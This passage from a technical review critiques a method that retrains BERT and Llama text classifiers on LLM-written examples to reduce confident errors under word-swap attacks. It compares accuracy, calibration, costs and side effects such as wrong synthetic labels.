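Retraining barely changed how often the attack succeeded (last two columns), but it made the classifiers less confident in their wrong labels. For the classifier trained without negative words, the attack worked slightly more often after retraining, yet the number of confident errors fell by 81%. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that general robustness hardly changed in this test, but they still count the result as a success against blind spots.

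### How many errors retraining corrected

An appendix to the paper lists accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after perturbation, which allows the same check in the main experiments. Multiplying the change in this accuracy by the size of the test set gives the change in the total number of errors, confident or not.

| Setting | New data from | Confident errors | Accuracy under attack | Change in all errors |
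|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT, words | People | 952 → 418 | 9.80% → 12.99% | 55 fewer |
| MRPC, BERT, words | Language model | 952 → 851 | 9.80% → 17.40% | 131 fewer |
| MRPC, Llama, words | People | 301 → 144 | 13.85% → 12.43% | 24 more |
| IMDB, BERT, words | Language model | 1,882 → 1,241 | 10.18% → 10.44% | 33 fewer |
| IMDB, BERT, characters | Language model | 1,682 → 1,448 | 9.54% → 21.43% | 1,486 fewer |
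| QNLI, BERT, words | People | 1,923 → 2,028 | 8.91% → 14.89% | 327 fewer |

The first row shows the paper's best result, a 56% fall in confident errors. BERT made 534 fewer of them, but only 55 fewer errors in total. The other 479 or so predictions were still wrong, with BERT's confidence in them now below the threshold.

A short formula separates the two effects. Let $E$ be the number of errors after the attack and $q$ the share of them with confidence of at least $\tau$, so that the number of confident errors is $U = Eq$. With 0 for the original classifier and 1 for the retrained one,

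$$U_0 - U_1 = (E_0 - E_1)\,q_0 + E_1\,(q_0 - q_1)$$

The first term is the part of the fall due to fewer errors, and the second is the part due to lower confidence in the remaining errors. In the first row of the table, $E$ drops from 1,556 to 1,501 and $q$ from 0.612 to 0.278. Fewer errors account for 34 of the 534, and lower confidence accounts for 500.

By the formula, fewer errors account for only 14% of the total fall across all 12 settings with the language model's data, and 19% with people's data. These figures assume the counts include inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack. If the counts include only inputs the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, the shares rise to about 18% and 25%.

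The classifiers differed in ways the averages don't show. With data from the language model, BERT's accuracy under attack rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points and Llama's by 0.1. With data from people, BERT's rose by 4.5 points and Llama's fell by 1.3. Llama's confident errors still fell by about a quarter with either kind of data, so almost all of its improvement came from lower confidence.

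BERT became more accurate under attack in 11 of its 12 comparisons. On IMDB with character changes, the language model's data removed almost 1,500 errors. Confident errors fell by 234, and the formula attributes 221 of these to the drop in total errors. So the method can correct errors, at least in a small classifier, but the count of confident errors doesn't reliably show when it has. On QNLI with word swaps, for example, people's data gave BERT 327 fewer errors in total but 105 more confident ones. The paper treats this as the only setting where the method failed.

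Which teacher was better also depended on the measure in eight of the 12 settings. On MRPC, people's data gave the lower count in all four settings, but the language model's data gave the higher accuracy under attack in all four. Choosing a teacher by the counts alone would often have meant choosing the one that corrected fewer errors.

There is a problem with the accuracy figures themselves. The usual definition of an attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors:

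$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For the original BERT on IMDB with character changes, this gives $(95.40 - 9.54)/95.40 = 90.0\%$, but the same table lists a success rate of 59.41%. At that rate, accuracy under attack would be 38.7%, not 9.54%. The paper defines the rate as the percentage of successful attempts "to failed ones", which doesn't produce 59.41% either. The two rows may come from different runs or different subsets of the data.

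Relying on any single accuracy figure is therefore unwise. The general conclusion is safer because the reported success rates also support it. On average over the 12 settings, those rates fell by only 1.8 percentage points with the language model's data and 0.5 points with people's data.

### Why the count can fall while the labels stay wrong

The count is very sensitive to small changes in confidence because of how these attacks work. Chen (2024), in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, a master's thesis from Delft, explains that DeepWordBug lowers the score of the correct label until the classifier makes an error. TextFooler, in its standard settings, stops at the same point. Because neither attack goes on to raise confidence in the wrong answer, most of the resulting errors lie only a little past the point where the two classes are equally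 likely. For the original BERT on IMDB with word swaps, only about one error in six reached a confidence of 0.65.

Suppose a review's true label is "negative" and the classifier gives that label a score of 2.0. As in the earlier examples, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Each word swap lowers the score by 0.95. The last column shows the results after temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$.

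| Word swaps | Predicted label | Confidence | Confidence at $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 | negative | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 | negative | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | positive | 0.70 | 0.64 |

After three swaps, both versions give the wrong label, but temperature scaling lowers the error's confidence from 0.70 to 0.64, so it is no longer counted, as in the earlier "dejected" example. At this temperature, an error needs an original confidence of about 0.72 to still be counted.

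New training data can act in a similar way. If 30% of the training texts with a certain kind of wording have the opposite label from the rest, and nothing else distinguishes them, the loss is lowest when the classifier's confidence on that wording is 0.70. Ambiguous or mislabelled examples would lower confidence in this way, which might explain why the data from people on MRPC lowered the count of unknown unknowns so much more than the number of errors. The paper reports no check of the labels that could confirm this.

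Lower confidence in errors helps if someone reviews the predictions below $\tau$, but confidence in correct predictions can fall too. In the table, confidence in the correct prediction after one swap drops from 0.74 to 0.67, and a slightly higher temperature would send that prediction to review as well. Judging the benefit therefore requires knowing how many correct predictions also fell below the threshold.

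One way to test whether retraining does more than a higher threshold would is to compare classifiers at the same review load. Suppose the original classifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 predictions, 900 of them wrong, while the retrained one accepts 7,500, 600 of them wrong. The number of accepted errors has fallen by a third, but reviewers have 1,500 more predictions to read. If the original classifier also makes 600 errors when its threshold is raised until it accepts only 7,500 predictions, retraining has no advantage over a higher threshold. If it makes 800, retraining has improved the order in which the classifier ranks its predictions. Temperature scaling cannot improve this measure in a two-class task, since it leaves the order unchanged.

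Lippmann and colleagues argue that their method improves calibration because the classifier became less confident in its errors across the whole range, including those above 0.9. The fall above 0.9 is useful because those errors would pass even a strict confidence threshold. But calibration also depends on the classifier's confidence in its correct predictions, and the paper does not report expected calibration error. Lippmann claims in one passage of the dissertation that the method preserves a similar level of calibration and in another that it improves calibration, without new measurements for either claim.

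According to results in the appendix, the attacks also had to change more of each text to fool the retrained classifiers. On average over the 12 settings, they changed 7.4% of the words for the original classifiers, 8.4% after training on the language model's data and 10.1% after training on people's data. With BERT on IMDB, people's data raised the number of swapped words from about 11 per review to about 21. Relabelling reached 8.3%, so the language model's explanations gained almost nothing over it on this measure. A review with 21 swapped words is also more likely to have lost its original meaning, in which case the changed prediction may not be an error.

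### Choosing which errors to explain

The Delft procedure randomly selects which of the errors it finds to explain. In a thesis, Chen tested whether a more careful selection would help. Lippmann and Yang were among the supervisors, so the work is not independent, but Chen repeated part of their experiment with different settings and also reported the average confidence.

Chen selected errors by data valuation, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a classifier's performance. One model assigns each example a probability of being selected. A simple classifier then trains on the selected examples, and the first model gets a reward when the classifier does well on a small validation set. After 2,000 rounds, the selection probability serves as the example's value. Chen perturbed the most valuable training examples with DeepWordBug. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003,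 then explained the resulting errors and wrote new examples.

Chen expected valuable examples to come from parts of the data that the training set covers poorly, where blind spots are likely. Chen also tried a weighted loss, in which valuable examples count for more during retraining. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.65.

| Training | IMDB: confident errors | IMDB: accuracy under attack | MRPC: confident errors | MRPC: accuracy under attack | MRPC: mean confidence |
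|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10,024 | 24.1% | 387 | 15.9% | 83.3% |
| New examples from random errors | 9,978 | 24.9% | 371 | 15.6% | 84.0% |
| New examples from valuable data | 10,404 | 19.6% | 421 | 16.3% | 82.9% |
| Weighted loss only | 9,902 | 24.0% | 337 | 18.9% | 75.4% |
| Random errors and weighted loss | 9,851 | 21.5% | 387 | 15.7% | 83.6% |
| Valuable data and weighted loss | 9,906 | 19.4% | 313 | 15.5% | 73.3% |

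Without the weighted loss, choosing examples by value raised the number of confident errors on both tasks, while random selection lowered it slightly. Chen suggests that the high-value examples concentrated on one blind spot and that the randomly chosen errors were more varied. A simpler reason to doubt selection by value is that a high value means only that an example helps the classifier's accuracy. A typical review can do that even if the classifier is not confidently wrong about similar reviews.

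Random selection reduced the count by only 0.5% on IMDB and 4.1% on MRPC, and this small effect matters more for the Delft method. For BERT with the same attack, Lippmann and colleagues reported falls of 13.9% and 5.8% with the language model's data. The experiments differ in several ways, so this is not a failed replication. Chen trained for two passes over the data rather than the original study's ten, and used a smaller version of BERT for MRPC. On IMDB, 40% of Chen's test reviews became confident errors under attack, compared with 13% in the original study. Still, the result suggests that the size of the benefit depends a lot on how a team trains its classifier.

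The decreases are also small enough that they could be due to chance. On MRPC, the number of confident errors fell by 16, but for a count of 387 out of 1,725 test inputs, the choice of inputs alone gives a standard error of about 17. On IMDB, the number fell by 46, and the standard error is about 77. Testing both versions on the same inputs removes some of this variation, but retraining from a different random starting point adds more. Chen used a fixed starting point and left repeated runs to future work.

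The count of confident errors can be misleading, as the results with the weighted loss show. Used alone on MRPC, the weighted loss cut confident errors from 387 to 337, but it also lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs from 81.0% to 69.9% and mean confidence from 83.3% to 75.4%. Chen attributes the lower count to the loss of confidence, not to the removal of blind spots, and recommends reporting the count and mean confidence together. On IMDB, random errors with the weighted loss gave the lowest count, but accuracy under attack fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about 650 more errors among 25,000 reviews.

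The choice of threshold also changes the ranking. At 0.9, the combination of valuable data and weighted loss did best on IMDB, cutting confident errors by 20.3%, from 3,503 to 2,792. At 0.65, it cut them by only 1.2%. It also had the lowest accuracy under attack of any version. A company that reviews every prediction below 0.9 might accept more errors in total in exchange for fewer unreviewed ones, if it could afford the extra reviewing.

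Chen also plotted reliability curves, which compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, and found no clear difference between the versions. Chen concludes that such curves are not a good measure of blind spots. The curves also don't support the idea that training on the new examples improves calibration.

In a third test, closer to ordinary distribution shift, Chen trained a spam classifier on emails and tested it on text messages. New examples from valuable data cut the confident errors under attack by about 10%, from 1,684 to 1,509, but accuracy on unperturbed messages fell from 37.1% to 34.2%. Both accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the reduction in confident errors means little. The test had no version with examples from random errors, so it cannot show whether selection by value helped.

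### Comparisons that are missing

The most important missing comparison is with untargeted augmentation. If GPT-3.5 had written 500 film reviews without being given any errors, BERT would still have trained on 500 fluent new texts from a stronger model. If those reviews lowered the number of unknown unknowns by 20% and the targeted ones lowered it by 23%, the explanations would have contributed three percentage points, and a team could skip the search for errors.

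Relabelling cannot fill this role because, unlike the Delft procedure, it takes its texts from the existing data and involves no explanations. Either difference could account for a gap between the two methods.

The second research question in Lippmann's dissertation is how well targeted data works "compared to untargeted augmentation". In the concluding chapter, Lippmann recommends diagnosis-based examples over general augmentation. But the experiments on confident errors repeat the results of the 2025 paper, which compare targeted data only with relabelling, so the recommendation goes beyond the evidence.

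The test with photographs of glasses by Cabrera and colleagues, described earlier, included such a control, and the pictures from suspected blind spots helped most. That supports targeting in general, but the pictures were real, people had chosen the groups, and the test measured errors at every level of confidence. A similar experiment with text would need three equal-sized sets of generated examples: one written from explanations of the classifier's real errors, one from explanations of another classifier's errors, and one without explanations. The second set would show whether explanations have to be right for the classifier being tested or only have to encourage variety.

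The Delft paper also gives only one number per setting, with no repeated runs. If the number of confident errors varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 60, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 85, so a fall of 100 could easily be luck. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference in averages would be 38, and a fall of 100 would be fairly convincing. The paper's larger falls are probably real, but some of the smaller ones may not be, such as the 22 fewer errors for Llama on QNLI with people's data.

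The researchers did not test recalibration, which would have been the easiest of the missing comparisons to run. They could have applied temperature scaling to each original classifier, choosing $T$ on perturbed validation inputs, and counted the unknown unknowns again without retraining. For Llama, whose accuracy under attack hardly changed, this might have matched the effect of the new examples.

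The researchers attacked each retrained classifier afresh, so the original BERT's 952 errors on MRPC and the retrained one's 418 involve different versions of the same sentences. A fresh attack is the right test of whether an attacker can still fool the classifier, but it does not show whether retraining corrected the original errors. Testing that would require running the old perturbed texts through the retrained classifier. Some would be classified correctly by chance after any retraining, so the baseline would have to be a classifier retrained without the new examples.

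## Costs and side effects of targeted synthetic data

Retraining can change a classifier's answers on any kind of input, including those it used to get right. The new examples also cost money and can bring wrong labels and the teacher's tendencies into the training data. Lippmann and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed and that examples from a language model cost only $46, but these two findings don't cover all the expenses and side effects.

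### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Retraining on synthetic data lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs in 22 of 24 comparisons, though accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all 24.

| New training data | Settings where accuracy fell | Average change (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled errors | 9 of 12 | −0.44 | 1.64 |
| Language model's examples | 11 of 12 | −0.51 | 0.99 |
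| People's examples | 11 of 12 | −0.53 | 0.99 |

Relabelling lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point in two cases, BERT on IMDB (1.14 points) and BERT on QNLI (1.64 points). The QNLI drop added about 90 errors to the about 550 that the classifier already made on 5,463 test inputs. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, losing even half a point means 10% more errors on ordinary inputs.

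Any single fall in accuracy could be due to chance. Lippmann and colleagues measure this accuracy before the attack, so an original classifier should have one score per task. Yet they list both 90.08% and 90.72% for Llama on QNLI, and both 94.84% and 95.40% for BERT on IMDB. If these scores come from separate training runs, runs differ by about as much as the average fall. One of the largest falls may be a typo, because the main table has 94.41% where the appendix has 95.41%. More than 20 falls in 24 comparisons are harder to explain by chance, although the comparisons share test sets and so are not independent.

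### Robustness against accuracy

Lippmann and colleagues contrast their result with *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Tsipras and co-authors. Robustness and accuracy can conflict, for example, when a shortcut helps on familiar data. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it in 90% of pictures, because some are blurred, while the background matches the label in 95%. A classifier that uses the background can reach 95% accuracy on pictures like those in training, while one that ignores it can reach only 90% but keeps that accuracy when the backgrounds change.

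The loss can be much larger. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added four artificial cues, including a border and a colour tint, to small photographs of cats and dogs. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network got 99.2% of similar test pictures right, but none in its worst group, the combination of misleading cues it handled worst. Randomising all four cues during training raised accuracy in that group to 70.9%. A network can reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so randomising the cues lowers accuracy by about 26 points as long as the cues keep matching the labels.

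The Delft results are weak evidence against such a trade-off, because not all the classifiers became more robust. Llama's accuracy under attack hardly changed with the language model's data and fell with people's data. Its ordinary accuracy still fell in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.6 points with the language model's data and 0.7 with people's.

The paper also reports a link between accuracy and brittleness in its test with deliberate blind spots, where the attack succeeded less often against less accurate classifiers. This link probably comes from how the success rate is calculated. The classifier trained without negative words had an accuracy and an attack success rate of 76.64%, and the two figures are nearly equal for the other classifiers with reduced training sets. If the success rate is a share of all inputs, the attack turned almost every correct prediction into an error,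 and it succeeded less often against less accurate classifiers because they made fewer correct predictions.

### Repairs that expose another shortcut

A classifier often relies on several shortcuts, and correcting for one can increase the errors caused by another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in a classifier that had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

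The table shows accuracy on familiar pictures and how many points it dropped when one or both cues were misleading. The first three repairs use group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

| Training | Familiar pictures | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Repair for background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
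| Repair for object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Repair for both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Each repair aimed at one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. The last row is the researchers' method, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture and combines their outputs. It handled both cues and lost less than a point of accuracy on familiar pictures, so a team can avoid a large loss of accuracy, at least when it knows all the shortcuts.

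Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which the car and the two cues contribute to the score of the correct label. Suppose the car always adds 2, the background adds or subtracts 3, and the object adds or subtracts 2.5. The prediction is correct if the total is positive. Completely repairing the background cue removes its contribution.

| Picture | Share of training data | Original score | Score after the background repair |
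|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 90.25% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The object has the same weight as before, but a misleading background no longer overrides it. On data like the training set, the error rate rises from 0.25% to 5%, although the lowest score improves from −3.5 to −0.5. Repairing the object as well would make every prediction correct.

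Photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark, showed the same pattern. Repairing only the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. In another test, Alavi gave the cat and dog pictures eight cues and repaired four. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. This is evidence that repairing known blind spots does not also correct unseen ones, unless they share a cause, as the white dogs and black cats did. However, the eight cues were designed to be independent, and real shortcuts may overlap more.

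The side effects of the Delft method are probably milder, because it adds only 2% to the training set and doesn't remove a cue from every example. But the paper reports only overall accuracy, which can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained one classifier on the same data from different random starting points. The versions had almost identical accuracy, between 86.8% and 86.9%, but gave different answers on about 9.5% of the test inputs. A net loss of half a point could therefore come from a few dozen new errors, or from several hundred new errors nearly offset by corrections. Counting the inputs that went from right to wrong would distinguish these cases, and reading some of them would show whether they have anything in common.

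### Wrong labels from the teacher

Synthetic training examples can have wrong labels even after filtering. Khan and Misri used a language model to generate training examples for a classifier that sorts messages such as support tickets. The model wrote each message to fit an intended label, then labelled it again without being given the intended label, and only messages whose two labels matched were kept. A model from another family still gave a different label to 3.5% of 1,065 test items, though some of those differences may be the second model's mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a human expert overturned 12 of 400 labels (3.0%) for product descriptions. A panel of language models had already accepted all 400, so unchecked labels are probably less accurate.

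How much labelling mistakes reduce accuracy depends on the kind of mistake. When Khan and Misri replaced about 10% of the training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy hardly changed. Replacing 20% at random lowered it by 3.4 points, and replacing 20% with the option the classifier most easily confuses with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, but they fit the earlier expectation that consistent mistakes do more harm than scattered ones. The language model's own mistakes seem to often be the more harmful kind. In 16 of 33 disagreements over messages with several named options, the second model chose the easily confused one.

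*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that a language model's label errors follow a different pattern from artificial noise, so tests with random errors may be too optimistic. In an extreme case from *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), accuracy on a product classification task was 66.05% with labels from a small language model and 96.26% with the correct labels.

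In that case the language model had labelled the whole training set. In the Delft procedure, if 5% of the new labels were wrong, those errors would make up only 0.1% of the enlarged set. They would do little general harm, but they would fall on the unusual wordings the teacher is writing about, where few real examples contradict them.

Wrong labels can also make a repair look successful. In every run where Khan and Misri corrupted labels, the classifier's mean confidence fell below its accuracy. Their calibration step used some of the corrupted labels, which may partly explain this result. Still, it supports the earlier suspicion that bad examples can reduce the number of confident errors without correcting them.

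Mistakes are especially harmful when a second shortcut remains. In Alavi's linear model with balanced classes, let $p$ be how often the bird itself points to the right label, and $\rho$ how often the one unrepaired cue does. The share of training pictures with wrongly accepted edits, which change the bird but keep the old label, must stay below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

If the bird is always informative and a watermark matches the label 90% of the time, the limit on wrong edits is 10%. Beyond it, the watermark matches the training labels more often than the bird does, so the classifier does better in training by relying on the watermark. In the experiment, with only the background repaired, a 5% rate of wrong edits was enough to cut accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then adjusted the formula for the unequal class sizes and got a limit of 3%, which fits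 the data but is weaker evidence because it came after the result. Alavi also edited every training picture, so the percentages don't carry over to a method that adds 2% more pictures.

### Repetitive examples

Synthetic text tends to vary less than human-written text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a lexical diversity of 89.15 for human data and 79.60 for synthetic data. It found no significant difference between small and large models, so generating the data with a larger model may not make it more diverse.

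*Synthline* (2025) compared real software requirements with ones generated by GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The average similarity between two texts was 0.544 for the real data, 0.612 for GPT-4o and 0.649 for DeepSeek. The paper also reports about one-sixth as many distinct words per text in the synthetic sets, but those sets were about 50 times larger, and larger collections repeat words more.

Repetitive synthetic data can weaken a repair because the classifier can learn the style of the examples along with the intended correction. If every synthetic review names an invented film and then says it "had potential", the classifier may learn that "thoughtless" is negative in reviews like these but still misread it in a real one.

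Rewriting real examples avoids much of this loss of diversity. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), rewritten texts shared about as few two-word phrases with one another as the originals did, while freely generated conversations shared about three times as many. But rewriting starts from inputs the team already has, so it suits abstraction better than extrapolation, which is meant to reach new kinds of input. Lower diversity doesn't always make a classifier worse. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used better prompts with the same tool as *Synthline*, and on some tasks its synthetic data matched human data or beat it by up to 15.4 points of F1.

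### Gaps that the teacher shares

If the teacher and the classifier get the same texts wrong, the teacher may confirm the mistake. Two models that choose at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher agreement, especially between accurate models and between models from one developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

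A second language model is therefore a weaker check on the teacher's labels than it seems. The problem is smaller in the abstraction step, because the errors come from a validation set with known labels and the teacher doesn't have to find them. In extrapolation, the teacher has to propose the failure itself, and it is least likely to propose one it would also make. BERT is much older and smaller than GPT-3.5, so they probably share fewer gaps than a current classifier and a teacher from the same developer would.

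### People or a language model

The Delft team paid 168 people a total of $1,072, at $12 an hour, and spent $46 on an equivalent amount of work by GPT-3.5. One set of new examples for each of the three tasks adds up to 2,668 examples, so each example cost about 40 cents from people and less than 2 cents from GPT-3.5.

The classifiers seem likely to have shared the examples that people wrote, in which case many examples were not written from the errors of the classifier they were meant to repair. If each combination of classifier and attack had its own set of examples, the 12 settings would need four sets per task. The participants worked about 70 hours in total, assuming each took 25 minutes, the time stated for one of the surveys. That allows a minute and a half per example, including the explanation, if there was one set per task, but only 24 seconds if there were four.

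Classifiers trained on people's data made few confident errors on MRPC, which Lippmann and colleagues attribute to familiarity with the task. However, classifiers trained on the language model's data made fewer errors in total under attack. On QNLI, some participants misunderstood the task, and a short test with known answers before the survey would probably have identified them.

The language model missed the "John 15" Bible reference that a crowdworker noticed. Lippmann and colleagues suggest that rare answers like this can reduce confident errors a lot, but they did not test this by removing the example and retraining. Few users would type "John 15" when they mean a date, so the observation, though clever, may not be very useful.

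These figures come from old models. The teacher was gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, released in November 2023, according to the 2024 version by Lippmann and colleagues. Llama 2 is also from 2023, and BERT is from 2018. A current teacher would probably make fewer mistakes and might recognise the Bible reference.

People may be more useful for checking examples than for writing them. At 20 seconds per label, checking 2,668 generated examples would take about 15 hours and cost $178 at the same wage. Adding the $46 for generating the examples brings the total to $224, about a fifth of what the human study cost.

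### When fewer confident errors mean more review

The company from the first example accepts predictions at a confidence of 0.9 or more and sends the rest of its 10,000 daily comments to moderators. Suppose retraining lowers the classifier's confidence and reduces its accuracy by half a point.

| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments accepted without review | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors among them | 420 | 300 |
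| Comments sent to moderators | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors among them | 900 | 1,070 |
| All errors by the classifier | 1,320 | 1,370 |

Confident errors have fallen by 29%, although the classifier makes 50 more errors in total. If the moderators make no mistakes, 120 fewer errors take effect each day. At 20 seconds per comment and $12 an hour, the extra 1,000 comments cost $67 a day to review, so the first day of reviewing costs more than the language model's examples did.

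Moderators also make mistakes. If they get 5% of the comments wrong, retraining reduces the total number of errors that take effect from 570 to 500, a gain of 70 instead of 120. The gain disappears at an error rate of 12%, which is plausible for hate speech, where people often disagree. If the company has no moderators, retraining makes things slightly worse.

In the dissertation, Lippmann proposes deciding which cases go to a person by the value of each outcome, not just by the classifier's confidence. If a wrong decision costs the company $5 and having a person read a case costs 7 cents, review is worth the money whenever the chance of an error is above 1.4%, so the confidence threshold should be 0.986. This is a better way to choose the threshold than defaulting to 0.9, but it requires an accurate estimate of the chance of error, and confidence isn't one inside a blind spot.

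### What else the money could buy

If labelling a film review takes a minute, $1,072 buys about 5,400 real labels, or 21% more training data for IMDB. Accuracy gains shrink as the training set grows. Khan and Misri estimate that doubling their training set from 1,200 to 2,400 examples adds 2.5 points of accuracy, while adding 100 to the full 2,818 adds 0.1. If a blind spot covers 1% of reviews, only about 54 of 5,400 randomly chosen reviews will fall in it. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) finds synthetic examples most useful when real ones are scarce.

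The $46 also excludes the cost of the labelled validation set in which the errors were found. For IMDB, that set has 12,500 reviews, which would cost $2,500 at the same price. A team that has such a set could instead train on most of it, increasing the number of real training reviews by up to half. The Delft paper does not compare its method with this option.

Recalibration and extra review are alternatives to targeted synthetic data. Recalibration by temperature scaling costs almost nothing and can reduce the number of confident errors, but it doesn't change any labels. Extra review corrects labels, and $1,072 would pay for moderators to read about 16,000 more comments. If a calibrated classifier had labelled these with a confidence of about 0.91, the moderators would find about 1,450 errors without the risk of new ones from retraining, but they would still miss the errors the classifier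 made with a confidence of 0.99.

**A larger classifier.** Without any repair, Llama made 52% to 69% fewer confident errors than the original BERT in the Delft tests. It also made fewer than every repaired version of BERT in all six combinations of task and attack. Its ordinary accuracy was more than eight points higher than BERT's on MRPC and about the same on the other two tasks. Llama has more than 60 times as many weights as BERT, so every prediction needs far more computation, and a team that chose BERT for its speed may not be able to switch. Where the hardware allows it, changing the classifier looks like a better first step than retraining BERT on new examples.

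A team could also use a language model to generate varied examples without first looking for the classifier's errors. Alavi trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. Classifiers with ordinary training scored 59.0%. Those trained on rewrites chosen by looking at the classifier's mistakes scored 62.8%, and those trained on all 12 kinds of rewrite scored 64.7%. Training without a diagnosis therefore did at least as well as training with one, though the difference is small. This comparison is close to the control that the Delft experiments lack.
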